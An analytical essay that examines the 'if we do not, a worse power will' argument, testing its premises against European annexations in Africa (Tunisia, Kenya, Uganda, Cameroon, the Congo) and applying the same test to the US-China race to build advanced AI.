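# "If we do not, a worse power will": forestalling arguments in imperial expansion and in the AI race

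## What does the argument claim, and how can it be tested?

A forestalling argument is the claim that we should take a power because a worse holder will take it if we do not. European governments used it in the nineteenth century to defend annexations in Africa and Asia. American politicians and technology executives use it today to defend building artificial intelligence quickly, with China as the worse holder. Because the argument depends on what the rival would otherwise do, a person who makes it can grant that taking the power has drawbacks, or even that it would be wrong if there were no rivals.

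Jules Ferry put a version of the argument to the French Chamber of Deputies on 28 July 1885. He had been prime minister twice, most recently until that March, and under him France had expanded into Tunisia, Annam and Tonkin, the last two in what is now Vietnam. The deputies were debating money for an expedition to Madagascar, but Ferry widened the subject to whether France, which Germany had defeated in 1871, should have an overseas policy at all. He asked whether its governments would let "others than ourselves" establish themselves in Tunisia and police the mouth of the Red River, and whether they would leave others to fight over equatorial Africa and settle the affairs of Egypt. The passage appears in extracts from the official record that Piton (2018) compiled for Sciences Po students in *Histoire des empires au 20ème siècle*. Other extracts, in Ferry's *Les fondements de la politique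 coloniale*, include his warning that France would fall from the first rank of nations to the third or fourth if it stood aside.

Readers looking for this passage in English may miss it because two teaching translations, Ferry's *On French Colonial Expansion* and Ferry's *Defending Conquest*, omit the lines about Tunisia. They also misdate the speech, to 1884 and 1883 respectively. *The Spectator* of 1 August 1885 shows that the speech was given in 1885, and reports that the Chamber approved the money for Madagascar by 291 votes to 142.

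A modern example comes from Donald Trump. On 13 September 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

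### The three rivalries

In 1870 Europeans controlled about 10% of Africa, nearly all of it close to the coast. By 1914, after what historians call the Scramble for Africa, they held almost 90%, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. Seven western European states took part, using steamships to travel inland and quinine to protect against malaria. Governments often started with something short of annexation. A government might declare a protectorate, which gave it control of a territory's foreign relations, and often more, without formally annexing it. It might license a private firm, known as a chartered company, to govern and trade in a territory. Or it might agree with its rivals on spheres of influence, areas that the others would leave to it. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which closed five months before Ferry spoke, gave the powers some common rules for making claims.

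The Great Game is the usual name for the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Russian armies moved south during the nineteenth century and subdued one Muslim khanate after another. British officials in India feared that Afghanistan would be next and India after it. Britain fought two wars in Afghanistan between 1839 and 1880 and came to treat it as a buffer state, an independent or semi-independent country between two rival powers.

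Companies do most of the competing in the AI race. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The two Chinese companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of the work depends on chips designed by Nvidia, an American firm, and the US government uses export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China. Several of these companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

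### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the forestalling argument has four premises.

1. *Rival premise.* The rival would take the power if we held back.
2. *Comparison premise.* The rival's control would be worse than ours, for a stated group of people.
3. *Effect premise.* Our taking the power keeps the rival out and does not spur it on.
4. *Necessity premise.* No third course, such as a treaty, a neutral zone or local independence, would do as well.

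Therefore we should take the power.

Speakers rarely state all four. Ferry, in the lines about Tunisia, did not name the rival. Trump named China but did not say why a Chinese win would be bad. Others have given a reason. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported on American officials who cast the United States as the superhero of the contest.

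An invented case shows why the argument needs every premise. Orvane, a small kingdom with one good harbour, lies between two empires, Blue and Red. Blue's ministers propose to annex it before Red does.

Suppose first that Red's cabinet discussed Orvane once and decided that the harbour would not pay for its garrison. Then the rival premise is false, and Blue's annexation takes away Orvane's independence without protecting its people from anything. Suppose instead that Red does intend to take Orvane, but taxes its provinces lightly and leaves their courts alone, while Blue runs its own on forced labour. Then Blue is the worse holder. The effect premise fails if Red is both coming and brutal, but Blue's annexation alarms Red's generals, and Red seizes the two neighbouring kingdoms and masses troops on the new border. Two other peoples have then lost their freedom as well, and Orvane becomes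 a future battlefield. The necessity premise fails if Red would have signed a treaty leaving Orvane as a neutral buffer, because Red only wanted to keep Blue's navy out of the harbour.

The comparison premise includes the words "for a stated group of people" because a rival's rule can be worse for one group and better for another. Red's rule might be better than Blue's for farmers in Orvane and ruinous for Blue's merchants, and a Blue minister who says that Red would be "worse" may have only the merchants in mind. Ferry told the Chamber that it was good fortune for the peoples of equatorial Africa to come under the protectorate of France or of England, so he did not think Africans would suffer if the British got there first. In his account, the French stood to lose. A deputy in Paris could find that persuasive, but it gave a Tunisian no reason to prefer a French protectorate to another country's.

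The premises also come in degrees, and an argument can fail even when each of them is more likely true than not. Put the harm to Orvane's people at 0 if they stay independent, 6 under Blue and 10 under Red. If Red is certain to come, annexation by Blue spares them 4. If the chance is only 55%, holding back costs them 5.5 on average, and annexation costs them 6 for sure. Blue should stay out, although Red is worse and will probably come. In symbols, let *p* be the chance that the rival moves, *R* the harm under the rival and *O* the harm under us, both measured against independence. Taking the power is better for the people concerned only if

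*p* × *R* > *O*.

If a rival has an even chance of coming, it therefore has to be more than twice as bad as we are for the argument to hold. This is the lenient version of the test, because it assumes that annexation keeps Red out completely and provokes no response.

Applying the scheme to AI requires care about what the "power" is. Only one country can hold Orvane at a time, but two countries can build the same kind of AI side by side. An American lead does not by itself stop Chinese engineers from finishing their own system a year later. A lead would shut the rival out, as a garrison does, only if it became a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Some people expect AGI or superintelligence to provide one. Those who doubt it can still want America ahead, but they need to explain what the lead would prevent China from obtaining.

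Ferry's speech also contains an argument that is easy to confuse with forestalling. "Superior races", he said, had a right over "inferior races" because they had a duty to civilise them. This is the civilising mission, the claim that foreign rule benefits the ruled whether or not a rival exists. It compares our rule with the life people had before we came, while a forestalling argument compares our rule with a rival's. An objection can therefore weaken one argument without weakening the other. Camille Pelletan, a deputy who opposed the policy, had asked whether these peoples had ever called the French in. Jules Maigne interrupted Ferry's claim about superior races by shouting that Ferry dared to say this in the country of the rights of man. Both are serious replies to the civilising mission, but someone who relies on forestalling can accept them and answer that an uninvited power is coming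 in any case, so the only choice left is which one.

The two arguments can even conflict. Ferry praised British rule in India for its justice and order. If he was right and the aim was to civilise, France had no reason to hurry into territory that Britain was about to take.

### Accurate and self-serving

Georges Clemenceau answered Ferry two days later, in a speech that Piton also reprints. He said the grand colonial doctrine had been made up to justify expeditions that France had already sent. He had a point about motive, since Ferry was defending his own record with an election approaching, and ended his speech by advising deputies on how to present the policy to their voters.

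He also had reasons for wanting Tunisia that would have applied even if no other government had been interested in it. He told the Chamber that a warship could carry no more than fourteen days' coal, so the navy had to have harbours where it could refuel, and that this was why France had needed Tunisia.

None of this settles whether another power was about to take Tunisia in 1881. That depended on what other governments intended, especially Italy's, and Clemenceau could have been wrong about Italy even if he was right about Ferry.

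A forestalling argument is accurate to the extent that its premises are true, and self-serving when the speaker gains if listeners act on it. Suppose the director of a Blue trading company, who will get the harbour concession if Blue annexes Orvane, warns that Red is coming. His warning is self-serving whether or not it is accurate. It is accurate if Red's regiments have their orders and the other premises hold, and inaccurate if he has invented the regiments. A retired consul with nothing to gain may give the same warning, and he too may be right or may have believed a rumour.

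The director may sincerely believe his self-serving argument. But if his interest would have led him to raise the alarm whether or not Red was coming, the alarm is almost no evidence about Red, and his listeners need evidence from elsewhere. His concession does not prove that Red was staying at home, either.

### The alternative nobody observed

That evidence is hard to get even long after the event. Suppose Blue annexes Orvane and Red never appears. Blue's ministers will claim that the annexation worked, and their critics will reply that Red was never coming. The outcome is consistent with both claims. Settling the dispute would require knowing what Red would have done if nobody had been in its way, and the annexation made that impossible to observe.

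The surviving records also lean towards annexations, so any collection of cases will too. A government that annexes a territory leaves behind treaties, parliamentary debates, and memoirs by officials who have every reason to stress the danger they averted. If it considers a territory but leaves it alone, and nothing happens, the only record may be an unpublished memorandum. This bias is hard to correct for in Africa, because so little unclaimed land was left by 1914 for comparison.

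When each government expands partly out of fear of the others, the final map doesn't show what any one of them would have done if the rest had held back. Gabriel Hanotaux, the French foreign minister, came close to claiming that a rival had always been on its way when he spoke at the unveiling of a statue of Ferry in 1896. He said that a general scramble was imminent when Ferry took office, and *The Spectator* reported the choice he described as whether France "was to stand aside and take nothing". The scramble had happened by 1896, but France had taken a large part in it.

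The best substitute for the missing observation is the rival's own archive. Red's cabinet minutes, budgets and instructions to its agents can show whether it meant to take Orvane. General staffs draw up plans for wars that no one intends to fight, so an order with money and troops attached is stronger evidence than a plan. The date of the order matters as much, because an order issued before Blue's move supports the rival premise, while one issued a month later may be a reaction to that move, in which case it counts against the effect premise instead.

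The next best evidence is how the rival behaved where nobody forestalled it. If Red had left three similar, unguarded harbours alone for twenty years, it was probably not about to seize the fourth. If it had taken each one as soon as it had the ships, Blue's alarm looks reasonable. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the places are, and a minister in Blue can always argue that Orvane was an exception.

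Historians can test the comparison premise by looking at how both empires governed the lands they already held at the time, and the necessity premise by looking at which treaties the rival offered, signed and kept. Private letters can help show whether the speaker believed the warning, but not whether the premises were true.

For AI, the best of these sources is mostly unavailable, because the Chinese leadership's internal papers are closed and nobody can say when they will open. Analysts have to work from what they can see of what Beijing funds, what Chinese companies build and release, and how each government responds to the other's moves and offers. Much of that conduct is already a response to American policy, including export controls, so it is only indirect evidence of what China would do if the United States held back.

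## Did Britain take Kenya and Uganda to keep Germany and France out?

For East Africa, unlike China, the internal papers are open. British officials wrote down why they wanted the territory, often within weeks of a rival's move. *The Scramble for East Africa* (Jonas Fossli Gjersø, 2015) uses their letters and memoranda to work out how Britain came to take what are now Kenya and Uganda between 1884 and 1895. Gjersø takes a side in the debate over British motives, and his choice of documents may favour that side, but the dates are hard to dispute.

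### Kilimanjaro, 1884–86

In the early 1880s the strongest power on the East African coast was the Sultan of Zanzibar, whose island state Britain had treated as a client since 1862. Britain had no colony on the mainland, but it had a naval squadron that hunted slave ships and a duty to protect the Indian merchants who lived in Zanzibar. In 1878 a Scottish shipowner, William Mackinnon, asked the sultan for a concession to develop the mainland, but Lord Salisbury, then the minister for India, secretly thwarted him.

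In May 1884 Harry Johnston set out for Kilimanjaro to collect plants for Kew Gardens and the Royal Society. He also brought home treaty forms signed by six chiefs of nearby Taveta. That July he wrote to the government that the country was "eminently suited for European colonization" and that "within a few years it must be either English, French or German".

His letter set off a debate in the Foreign Office. On 9 October Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, told Sir John Kirk, his consul-general in Zanzibar, that Britain should not miss the chance of a foothold there, citing commerce and the fight against the slave trade. Clement Hill, deputy head of the office's Africa Department, added that ships going to India round the Cape might need the harbours. By December Hill was writing that it was "now or never". The office most feared that France or Germany would get in first, and Hill took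 comfort that no European power had yet reached Kilimanjaro.

Two weeks earlier Kirk had warned of "mysterious Germans travelling inland". They were Carl Peters and his colleagues from the Society for German Colonisation, a private body, who were acquiring land between the coast and Lake Tanganyika. Germany declared a protectorate over that land in March 1885.

The rival was real, and Peters was hardly reacting to British plans, which were confidential and had not been carried out when he landed. He had encouragement from Germany, where the explorer Gustav Fischer had recommended the region for European settlement at a public exhibition in Hamburg in January 1884. Granville wrote to Kirk before anyone in London knew about Peters. He had other reasons for wanting the country, but fear of a rival made him hurry. The slave trade and the hope of commerce had both existed in 1878, when no rival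 was in sight, and London stopped its own man from going in. The comparison is rough, because Salisbury and Granville belonged to different parties, but it suggests that rivalry made a difference.

Salisbury later said much the same. According to Hansard, he told the Lords on 10 July 1890 that Britain had until recently been master of most of Africa simply because it was master of the sea. He said Britain had managed without protectorates, then found that its position had no basis in international law and that it could not stop anyone else from landing.

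In May 1885 the British government told Berlin that it had "no intention of opposing" German colonisation near Zanzibar, and mentioned that some British capitalists had plans for the country between the coast and the lakes. By July two of these capitalists, Mackinnon and the Manchester cotton magnate James Hutton, doubted that a railway would pay for many years. Sir Percy Anderson, the head of the Africa Department, tried to persuade them by talking up the trade, and later told Johnston, "strictly in his private capacity", that a syndicate would have official recognition. The commercial interest he was encouraging would lobby his own ministers a few years later.

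The sultan tried to hold the interior. He sent a general to raise the Zanzibari flag in Chagga, where people expected the Germans to go next. But Britain, Germany and France had appointed a commission to define his territory, and on the mainland he kept only a coastal strip ten miles deep.

The land behind it went to Britain and Germany. In August 1886 Peters visited Mackinnon's estate in Argyllshire and, according to his own notes, asked whether Mackinnon would be satisfied with the provinces between Kilimanjaro and the Tana River. Mackinnon did not say no. In October the two governments drew their line accordingly, with Germany taking the south and Britain the north, which covered much of modern Kenya. Anderson recalled in 1892 that the guiding principle had been to divide the caravan routes to Uganda, so that the road from Mombasa fell on the British side and the road from Pangani on the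 German side.

### Uganda and the rumours of 1890

"Uganda" at this time usually meant the kingdom of Buganda, on the northern shore of Lake Victoria. The agreement of 1886 set no western boundary, so it left open who could claim the kingdom. In July 1887 Salisbury, by then prime minister, agreed with Berlin that each government would discourage its subjects from annexing land behind the other's sphere. According to Hansard for 19 May 1890, an MP read the Commons an extract from Salisbury's letter, in which he reported the German understanding that Germany would have a free hand south of the lake and Britain would open up the lands north of the line. On that reading, Britain was already entitled to claim Uganda.

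Mackinnon, who now ran the chartered Imperial British East Africa Company, hoped to add Equatoria to his concession. People believed this province of the southern Sudan was rich in ivory. Its governor, a German-born official in Egyptian service known as Emin Pasha, had been stranded since the Mahdists, a Muslim revolutionary movement, overran most of the Sudan. Mackinnon paid for much of the expedition that Henry Morton Stanley led to relieve him. Salisbury learned of the plan to take Equatoria only in February 1890, when the German ambassador showed him intercepted letters. By then the plan had failed, and Emin soon went to work for the Germans.

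The company gained Uganda by accident, as a consolation prize. Frederick Jackson, a company agent with orders "not to get into Uganda", had offered the company's flag and protection to Mwanga, the king of Buganda, who was fighting rivals for his throne. Mwanga accepted in December 1889. Sir Charles Dilke, a Liberal critic of the venture, gave the sequence of events in an 1894 debate, printed in Hansard under *Class V*. In February 1890 Mwanga also signed a treaty with Germany covering the same lands. In April he refused to sign one with the company, which forced him to sign in December.

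In March 1890 reports reached Zanzibar that Hermann Wissmann, the German imperial commissioner, was preparing a large expedition to secure Uganda. The British consul-general, Charles Euan-Smith, warned that the British company would have "no future before it" if Germany got there. Five days later he heard that Berlin had given Wissmann strict orders to drop the idea for the time being. After Bismarck fell from power, Wissmann resumed his preparations and asked the sultan for 500 porters. In May an MP asked the government about a claim that the French cardinal Lavigerie had agreed with the German company to keep British missions and trade out of Uganda (Hansard, *East and Central Africa*).

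Euan-Smith wanted a British consul in Uganda at once, but Salisbury refused. When negotiators met in May, the East African interior was eleventh on a list of thirteen points, and Anderson proposed starting with whatever neither side contested. The Germans immediately agreed to a line west from Lake Victoria along latitude 1° south, which left Uganda to Britain.

The resulting treaty is usually named after Heligoland, a North Sea island less than a mile long that Britain gave to Germany. In return, Germany consented to a British protectorate over Zanzibar and the small coastal sultanate of Witu. Uganda became part of a British sphere of influence but not a protectorate. The Spectator of 21 June 1890 wrote that Britain had come out "with our hands a little too full".

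Wissmann's porters and the treaty with Mwanga were signs of real German intent to take Uganda, but the German government had held Wissmann back once and gave up the kingdom as soon as the talks began. The danger came mostly from men on the spot, and Salisbury thought so too. He told the Lords that he had considered breaking off the talks and leaving the question of who should rule where to be settled over time. He decided against it because agents on both sides, "probably not distinguished by any great restraint over their feelings", would go on collecting conflicting treaties from chiefs until they fought and drew their governments in.

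### Two withdrawals and a reversal

The company could not afford to stay in Uganda. It put the cost of the garrison at £40,000 to £50,000 a year, and by August 1891 it had spent 60% of its original capital on the occupation. It decided to leave by the end of the year. Salisbury agreed and asked only that it keep the order quiet, since it "would not look well if published". The Church Missionary Society, an Anglican body with missionaries in Uganda, then raised money from its supporters to pay for another year. In May 1892 the company gave notice again, and Salisbury again accepted, asking only that it not leave spare weapons behind.

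The Liberals won that summer's election, and the decision passed to Lord Rosebery, the new foreign secretary. He was the only member of William Gladstone's cabinet who wanted to stay in Uganda, and he hinted that he would resign over it. His letters to Gladstone are about the danger of a massacre there. In 1885 General Charles Gordon had died at Khartoum after an earlier Gladstone government sent help too late, and Rosebery expected a repeat if missionaries and their converts were killed in Uganda. Gladstone argued that people would blame the company and Salisbury. Rosebery answered, "Unluckily, public opinion will, roughly, attach the responsibility to the Govt."

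The cabinet put off the evacuation for three months, and in November Rosebery chose Sir Gerald Portal, the consul-general in Zanzibar, to go and report. Portal had already written in his diary that leaving would "inevitably cause massacres", and he recommended staying. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in August 1894 and in May 1895 decided to declare another over the land between Uganda and the sea.

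Rosebery does not seem to have acted out of fear of a rival in September 1892, but he used the forestalling argument in public the following March. At a dinner he said that Britain was "pegging out claims for the future", and had to consider which countries must be developed "either by ourselves or some other nation". Henry Labouchere, a Radical MP, quoted the speech with disgust in a debate that Hansard records, and said he wished Uganda had fallen to the Germans. Gladstone protested that nobody had shown that Rosebery had mentioned Uganda. Arthur Balfour, speaking for the Conservatives, asked where else Rosebery could have meant.

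### Could a rival have cut off Egypt's water?

In the autumn of 1892 the missionary society, the company and the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society campaigned more or less together to keep Uganda. The company contributed a handbook by Ernest Bentley, one of its directors, with 237 arguments for holding the country and building a railway to it, and 60 passages caricaturing opposing arguments.

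One of the 237 was that giving up Uganda to "a civilised power" would put Egypt in danger. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882. Egypt watered its crops from the Nile, and the White Nile flows out of Lake Victoria. According to Bentley, whoever held the headwaters could divert or block them and "starve her population". Frederick Lugard, the company's commander in Uganda, also claimed in an 1893 book that a dam at the lake's outlet would deprive Egypt of its summer water supply.

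In this version of the argument, the rival would harm Egyptians and threaten Britain's position in Egypt, so how the rival would treat Ugandans doesn't matter. The argument was self-serving, because it came from a company that was losing about £50,000 a year and wanted the government to rescue its investment. Its accuracy depends on whether anyone could have built the dam.

Engineers of the time gave little reason to think that Germany or France could dam the Nile from Uganda. William Willcocks, a British hydrologist in Egyptian service, published a comprehensive book on Egyptian irrigation in 1889 that did not mention dams south of Egypt. In 1894 his superior, William Garstin, ruled out dams beyond Aswan as practically impossible on grounds of cost, because there was no limestone. Labouchere, who opposed taking Uganda, said that carrying goods the 600 miles there from the coast cost £300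 a ton. He may have picked a high figure, but even a fraction of it would have made a large dam ruinously expensive. Engineers did complete a dam at Owen Falls, close to the outlet of Lake Victoria, in 1954, but no German or French administration could have built one in the 1890s.

The soldiers who advised the government worried about things other than the Nile's water. Major Reginald Wingate, of Egyptian military intelligence, linked Uganda with Egypt's security because he feared that a European power there could march north and take Equatoria from the Mahdists. Herbert Kitchener, who commanded the Egyptian army, did not mention the water in his memorandum.

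### Robinson and Gallagher against their critics

The link between Uganda and Egypt was a lobbyist's talking point before historians made it the main explanation of the annexation. William Langer proposed it in the 1930s, and Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, writing with Alice Denny, made it famous in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). They reasoned that India mattered most to Britain, that the Suez Canal was the route to India, that holding the canal meant holding Egypt, and that holding Egypt meant keeping other powers away from the source of the Nile. They saw little other value in East Africa and called its annexation "a giant footnote" to the Indian empire (quoted in Gjersø 2016, *Britain and the Scramble for East Africa*).

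The theory is a forestalling argument because it holds that British ministers annexed Uganda mainly to deny it to others. Koponen (1993), in *The Partition of Africa*, treats the book as the leading example of explaining the scramble by great-power strategy.

Some documents support the view that Britain took Kenya and Uganda to keep Germany and France out. Before the talks of May 1890, Salisbury instructed Anderson to claim that "we ought to hold the whole of the Nile watershed". In the Lords that July, he defended acquiring Witu by arguing that a rival there could have cut Britain off "from the sources of the Nile". He added that the treaty left Britain with no European rival to fear, apart from Italy in Abyssinia, until it reached the borders of Egypt.

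Believers in the theory can also explain the gaps in the record. The word "Nile" does not appear in the published German documents on the negotiation, but a negotiator who badly wanted the river had good reason not to say so. Rosebery left strategy out of his letters to Gladstone in September 1892, but Gladstone wanted to leave Egypt and was unlikely to be persuaded by an argument for defending it. Salisbury was willing to see the company go, but Germany had signed Uganda away by then, and he may have thought the kingdom safe without a garrison. Gladstone told the Commons in 1893 that Salisbury's government had never implied it would abandon the country for good, and had meant to propose a railway.

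Gjersø disputes this, building on John Darwin's *Imperialism and the Victorians* (1997), which had already argued that the Nile story has little or no basis in the documents. Gjersø checked the archives and found officials discussing the slave trade, German misconduct and commercial prospects, but not the Nile. He thinks Salisbury's "watershed" was a convenient way of describing an area on a map, and an opening bid. He points out that in 1890 Salisbury declared a protectorate over Zanzibar but not over Uganda. The treaty bound only Germany, as Rosebery observed in the Lords, so if Salisbury feared for the Nile, he should still have worried about France, whose Catholic allies were strong in Buganda. Yet he would not spend £40,000 a year to keep the company there.

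Gjersø also emphasises a deal in which Mackinnon waived his company's claims in the western Nile basin in favour of the Congo Free State, the private colony of the Belgian king. Salisbury saw the deal and, according to Rosebery, found it "unobjectionable". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rosebery wrote only that Salisbury thought so "at first", and Salisbury's side disputed the king's belief that Salisbury had approved the deal.

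The evidence on Rosebery is firmer. He did "not think very highly of" Wingate's paper, and he struck a sentence recommending Wingate's view from the memorandum for the cabinet. He had made up his mind before Bentley's handbook came out. Gjersø concludes that officials took up the strategic case only afterwards, to justify spending £5 million on a railway to Lake Victoria that was supposed to cost £1.2 million. He gives three main motives for the annexation: stopping German expansion, satisfying local business interests and suppressing the slave trade cheaply. Ministers hoped that a railway would save the roughly £100,000 a year that the naval squadron cost.

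Gjersø's account is more convincing for 1884–86, when the papers discuss the Cape route but not the Nile, and for Rosebery's decision in 1892. The case is less clear for 1890, because Salisbury plainly saw some value in keeping Germany off the upper Nile, although not enough to give anything up for it. Both accounts allow for forestalling, but they disagree about whether ministers were protecting Egypt or trading and anti-slavery interests in East Africa itself.

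Koponen adds a caution to all of them, arguing that European leaders acted on expectations about Africa while knowing very little about it. Salisbury, for example, told the Lords that there had been a fierce conflict with Germany over Lake Ngami, in the south-west of the continent, although nobody knew its position to within 60 miles and it might turn out to be "only a bed of rushes".

### A verdict on each premise

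The premise that a rival would otherwise have taken the territory is true for Kilimanjaro in 1884. It is less certain that Germany would have gone on to take the rest of Kenya. Peters offered that land to Mackinnon, but this is weaker evidence of German restraint because Mackinnon already had the Foreign Office's backing. In Uganda the premise was plausible for a few months in 1890, but by 1894 there was little reason to expect Germany to take the country. France remained a possibility because it had Catholic friends in Buganda and a right to succeed to the Congo Free State, but there is no sign that it ordered a move on Uganda and committed troops or money to it.

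The premise that a rival would be worse holds for the company's shareholders and probably for the Protestant missions. For Africans, the government's own spokesman gave reason to doubt it. Sir Edward Grey, defending the protectorate in 1894, said that if Britain left, slave traders would take refuge in Uganda, and that if Britain would not deal with them then "others must have done it". He also said that the Germans and the Congo State were already driving slave traders out of their own territories. He was therefore describing Britain's rivals as allies against the slave trade, the evil Britain most often gave as its reason for being there. Kitchener would even have been content to hand Uganda to Belgium or Germany if they had not had "their hands full". How the empires treated the people they ruled is a separate question.

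As for the effect premise, the treaty of 1890 kept Germany out of Uganda. The protectorate came four years later, so it could not have done so. Earlier private attempts to get in first had made things worse. Stanley's expedition alarmed the German government in 1887, and the race for King Mwanga's signature produced competing treaties.

The necessity premise is strongest at the start. In December 1884 the Foreign Office looked for an alternative to taking the territory or leaving it to a rival. It asked Kirk whether the sultan could extend his rule to Kilimanjaro, but Germany's arrival ruled that out. By 1890 a treaty was available, and it kept Germany out without annexation, in exchange for a very small island. According to Dilke, when the company first proposed to leave Uganda, Salisbury advised it to pay Mwanga £1,000 a year to stay friendly to the missions and to British influence. Grey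 and Portal expected civil war if Britain left, and they may have been right, but that was a reason to keep order in Buganda and would have applied even if no other European power had wanted it.

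## How real were the rivals elsewhere in Africa?

Ferry never named the "others" who would have established themselves in Tunisia, but the obvious candidate was Italy. Tunisia lies across a narrow sea from Sicily, and thousands of Italians had settled in Tunisia. In 1880 the Italian shipping firm Rubattino, backed by a guarantee from the Italian state, bought the railway between Tunis and its port. France invaded the following spring, after raids from Tunisia into Algeria, and made Tunisia a protectorate.

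Italy was competing with France for influence in Tunis, but it is much less clear that it would have sent troops. *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85* (Foeken 1995) follows the historian Robert Hess in saying that Italy had no colonial aspirations at the time, and that some of its politicians acquired them only after Germany annexed parts of the African coast. That is a little too strong, because Rubattino had bought a harbour on the Red Sea in 1869 and the Italian state took it over in 1882, but one small harbour is poor evidence of a plan to occupy Tunisia. By keeping Italy out of Tunisia, France also pushed it towards Germany. Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance in 1882, partly out of anger over Tunis.

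In southern Africa, Britain worried that Germany would join up with the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent. In 1883 Adolf Lüderitz, a merchant from Bremen, acquired a long strip of the Atlantic coast north of the Orange River from Joseph Fredericks, the ruler of Bethanie. Germany took the area under its protection in 1884, and it became the core of German South West Africa, now Namibia. Far to the east was the Transvaal, a Boer republic. Between them was Bechuanaland, the country of the Tswana, where other Boers had recently set up two small republics, Stellaland and Goshen. If the Germans and Boers met there, they would cut the road north from Britain's Cape Colony. Britain sent Sir Charles Warren with about 4,000 troops. He dissolved the two republics without a battle, and Britain declared a protectorate in 1885.

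The Boers were a real rival, since they were already living on Tswana land, and Tswana rulers had their own reasons for wanting them out. The fear of Germany had much less basis. Lüderitz's claim was on the coast, the Kalahari desert lay between it and the Boers, and no German force was crossing the desert. Foeken notes that Robinson and Gallagher, who explained so much else by strategy, traced British policy in this region to Afrikaner nationalism. On that account, Britain would have had a motive to act in Bechuanaland even without Lüderitz's claim.

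### Cameroon, 1884

The British consul Edward Hewett had instructions to annex Cameroon for Britain, but he arrived about a week too late. On 12 July 1884 two kings of the Duala people, Bell and Akwa, had signed a treaty with agents of two German trading firms, Woermann and Jantzen & Thormählen. Aitken reprints the text in *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)*.

Bandah Panga, in *Legal analysis of German colonisation based on non-compliance with the German-Cameroon pre-treaty*, lists letters in which the Duala kings asked for British protection, one in 1879 and two in 1881. The British government did little about them. Hansard for 20 March 1884 records an MP asking why the consul, Hewett, was still in England after nine months away. The government replied that he had been severely ill and would return soon. On 11 July a British naval captain named Moore, who had heard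 that the Germans were there, begged the kings to sign nothing until Hewett came. King Bell answered that he wanted the consul within a week, because he might have made the Germans a conditional promise. Both kings had already accepted vouchers from the German firms, each worth 22,400 marks in trade goods.

The Germans had been making the same argument about Britain. Their traders remembered Fiji, where British decrees in 1875 had wiped out German claims to land and debts. Foeken describes a wider fear in German business circles that Britain and France had divided the whole West African coast and would shut everyone else out. He thinks the fear was exaggerated, because the Anglo-French agreement that started it covered only the coast from Senegal to Sierra Leone and was never ratified. Gustav Nachtigal, Bismarck's envoy, used the threat of Britain to excuse exceeding his orders. According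 to King's Collections' *Togoland treaty*, he signed a treaty that July in Togo, which was outside the area he was authorised to visit, and claimed that local rulers wanted protection against the British.

In Cameroon, though, the German traders were right about the threat from Britain. A British official was on his way to take the territory and arrived days too late.

The kings would have preferred Britain, but they cared more about the terms. Before they signed, they made the German consul, Emil Schulze, sign a list of conditions: white traders were to stay out of the inland markets, the Duala were to keep their farmland, and there were to be no customs duties. The same document stated that "we should like our country to annex with the government of any European power". Bandah Panga says the German administration systematically broke these conditions.

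Britain stayed in the region after losing Cameroon. *Europe and Africa*, an older history, describes Hewett making treaties with chiefs in the Oil Rivers, in the Niger delta, and competing with the Germans along the Cameroon border. The two governments were still negotiating the border between their protectorates the following March (Hansard, 16 March 1885).

### How Leopold II got the Congo

Until the mid-1870s Europeans had little on the lower Congo except trading houses, and British merchants dominated the trade of that coast. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but his ministers and Belgian businessmen did not, so he acted as a private person. In September 1876 he invited geographers to his palace in Brussels, where they founded an International African Association to open up Central Africa and suppress the slave trade. After Stanley reached the mouth of the Congo in 1877 and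 praised the river as a highway for commerce, Leopold hired him.

The king's next organisation was a committee of investors. When one of the main backers went bankrupt, Leopold bought out the rest and carried on under a new name, the International Association of the Congo. The association was in effect Leopold himself. Foeken, whose account is the basis for most of what follows, thinks he chose a name that people would confuse with the philanthropic association. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley and his staff founded about 35 posts and concluded more than 400 treaties, in which over 2,000 African leaders gave up their sovereign rights in return for protection.

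Leopold's competitor was Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, an Italian-born officer in the French navy, who guessed Stanley's purpose and set off to get there first. The French government avoided close involvement in his expedition in 1879. Brazza nevertheless obtained treaties from the Makoko, the king of the Bateke, and claimed land on the north bank for France. By the time he came home in 1882, opinion had changed, and the French parliament ratified the treaties that November.

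Ratification alarmed the British government, because France protected its colonial markets and might close the Congo to British trade. For decades Britain had refused to recognise Portugal's claim to the river's mouth, which Portugal based on having discovered it in 1482. Britain objected that Portugal would not suppress the overseas slave trade and that it, too, kept foreign goods out. But in a treaty signed on 26 February 1884, Britain recognised Portuguese rule on both banks of the lower river in return for wide concessions on trade and navigation. Britain wanted to put a weak ally at the river mouth before a strong rival could take it.

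Almost everyone else objected to the treaty. Lisbon's geographical society thought its conditions were humiliating. British chambers of commerce and churches complained about Portuguese tariffs and corruption. France had its own claims to protect, and on 7 June Bismarck told London that Portuguese control would harm other nations' trade and was unacceptable. Britain dropped the treaty.

It would have cut Leopold off from the sea, and he had been seeking support from other governments. He began with the United States, partly because an American charity had founded Liberia and he could present his own scheme as similar. The Americans recognised his association as a sovereign power on 22 April 1884, after his envoy had misled them about it. Someone in the British Foreign Office commented that they had "committed a great act of folly".

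The next day he made a deal with France. The French promised to respect his stations, and he gave them a right of first refusal, known as pre-emption. If he ever had to dispose of his African possessions, France could make the first bid. The concession was clever because it changed what his failure would mean for Britain and Germany. Previously, a British or German minister who thought Leopold's venture absurd could have waited for it to collapse. Now a collapse would probably hand the Congo to France, so the weaker Leopold looked, the more reason they had to prop him up. The Foreign Office called the deal "a shabby and mischievous trick".

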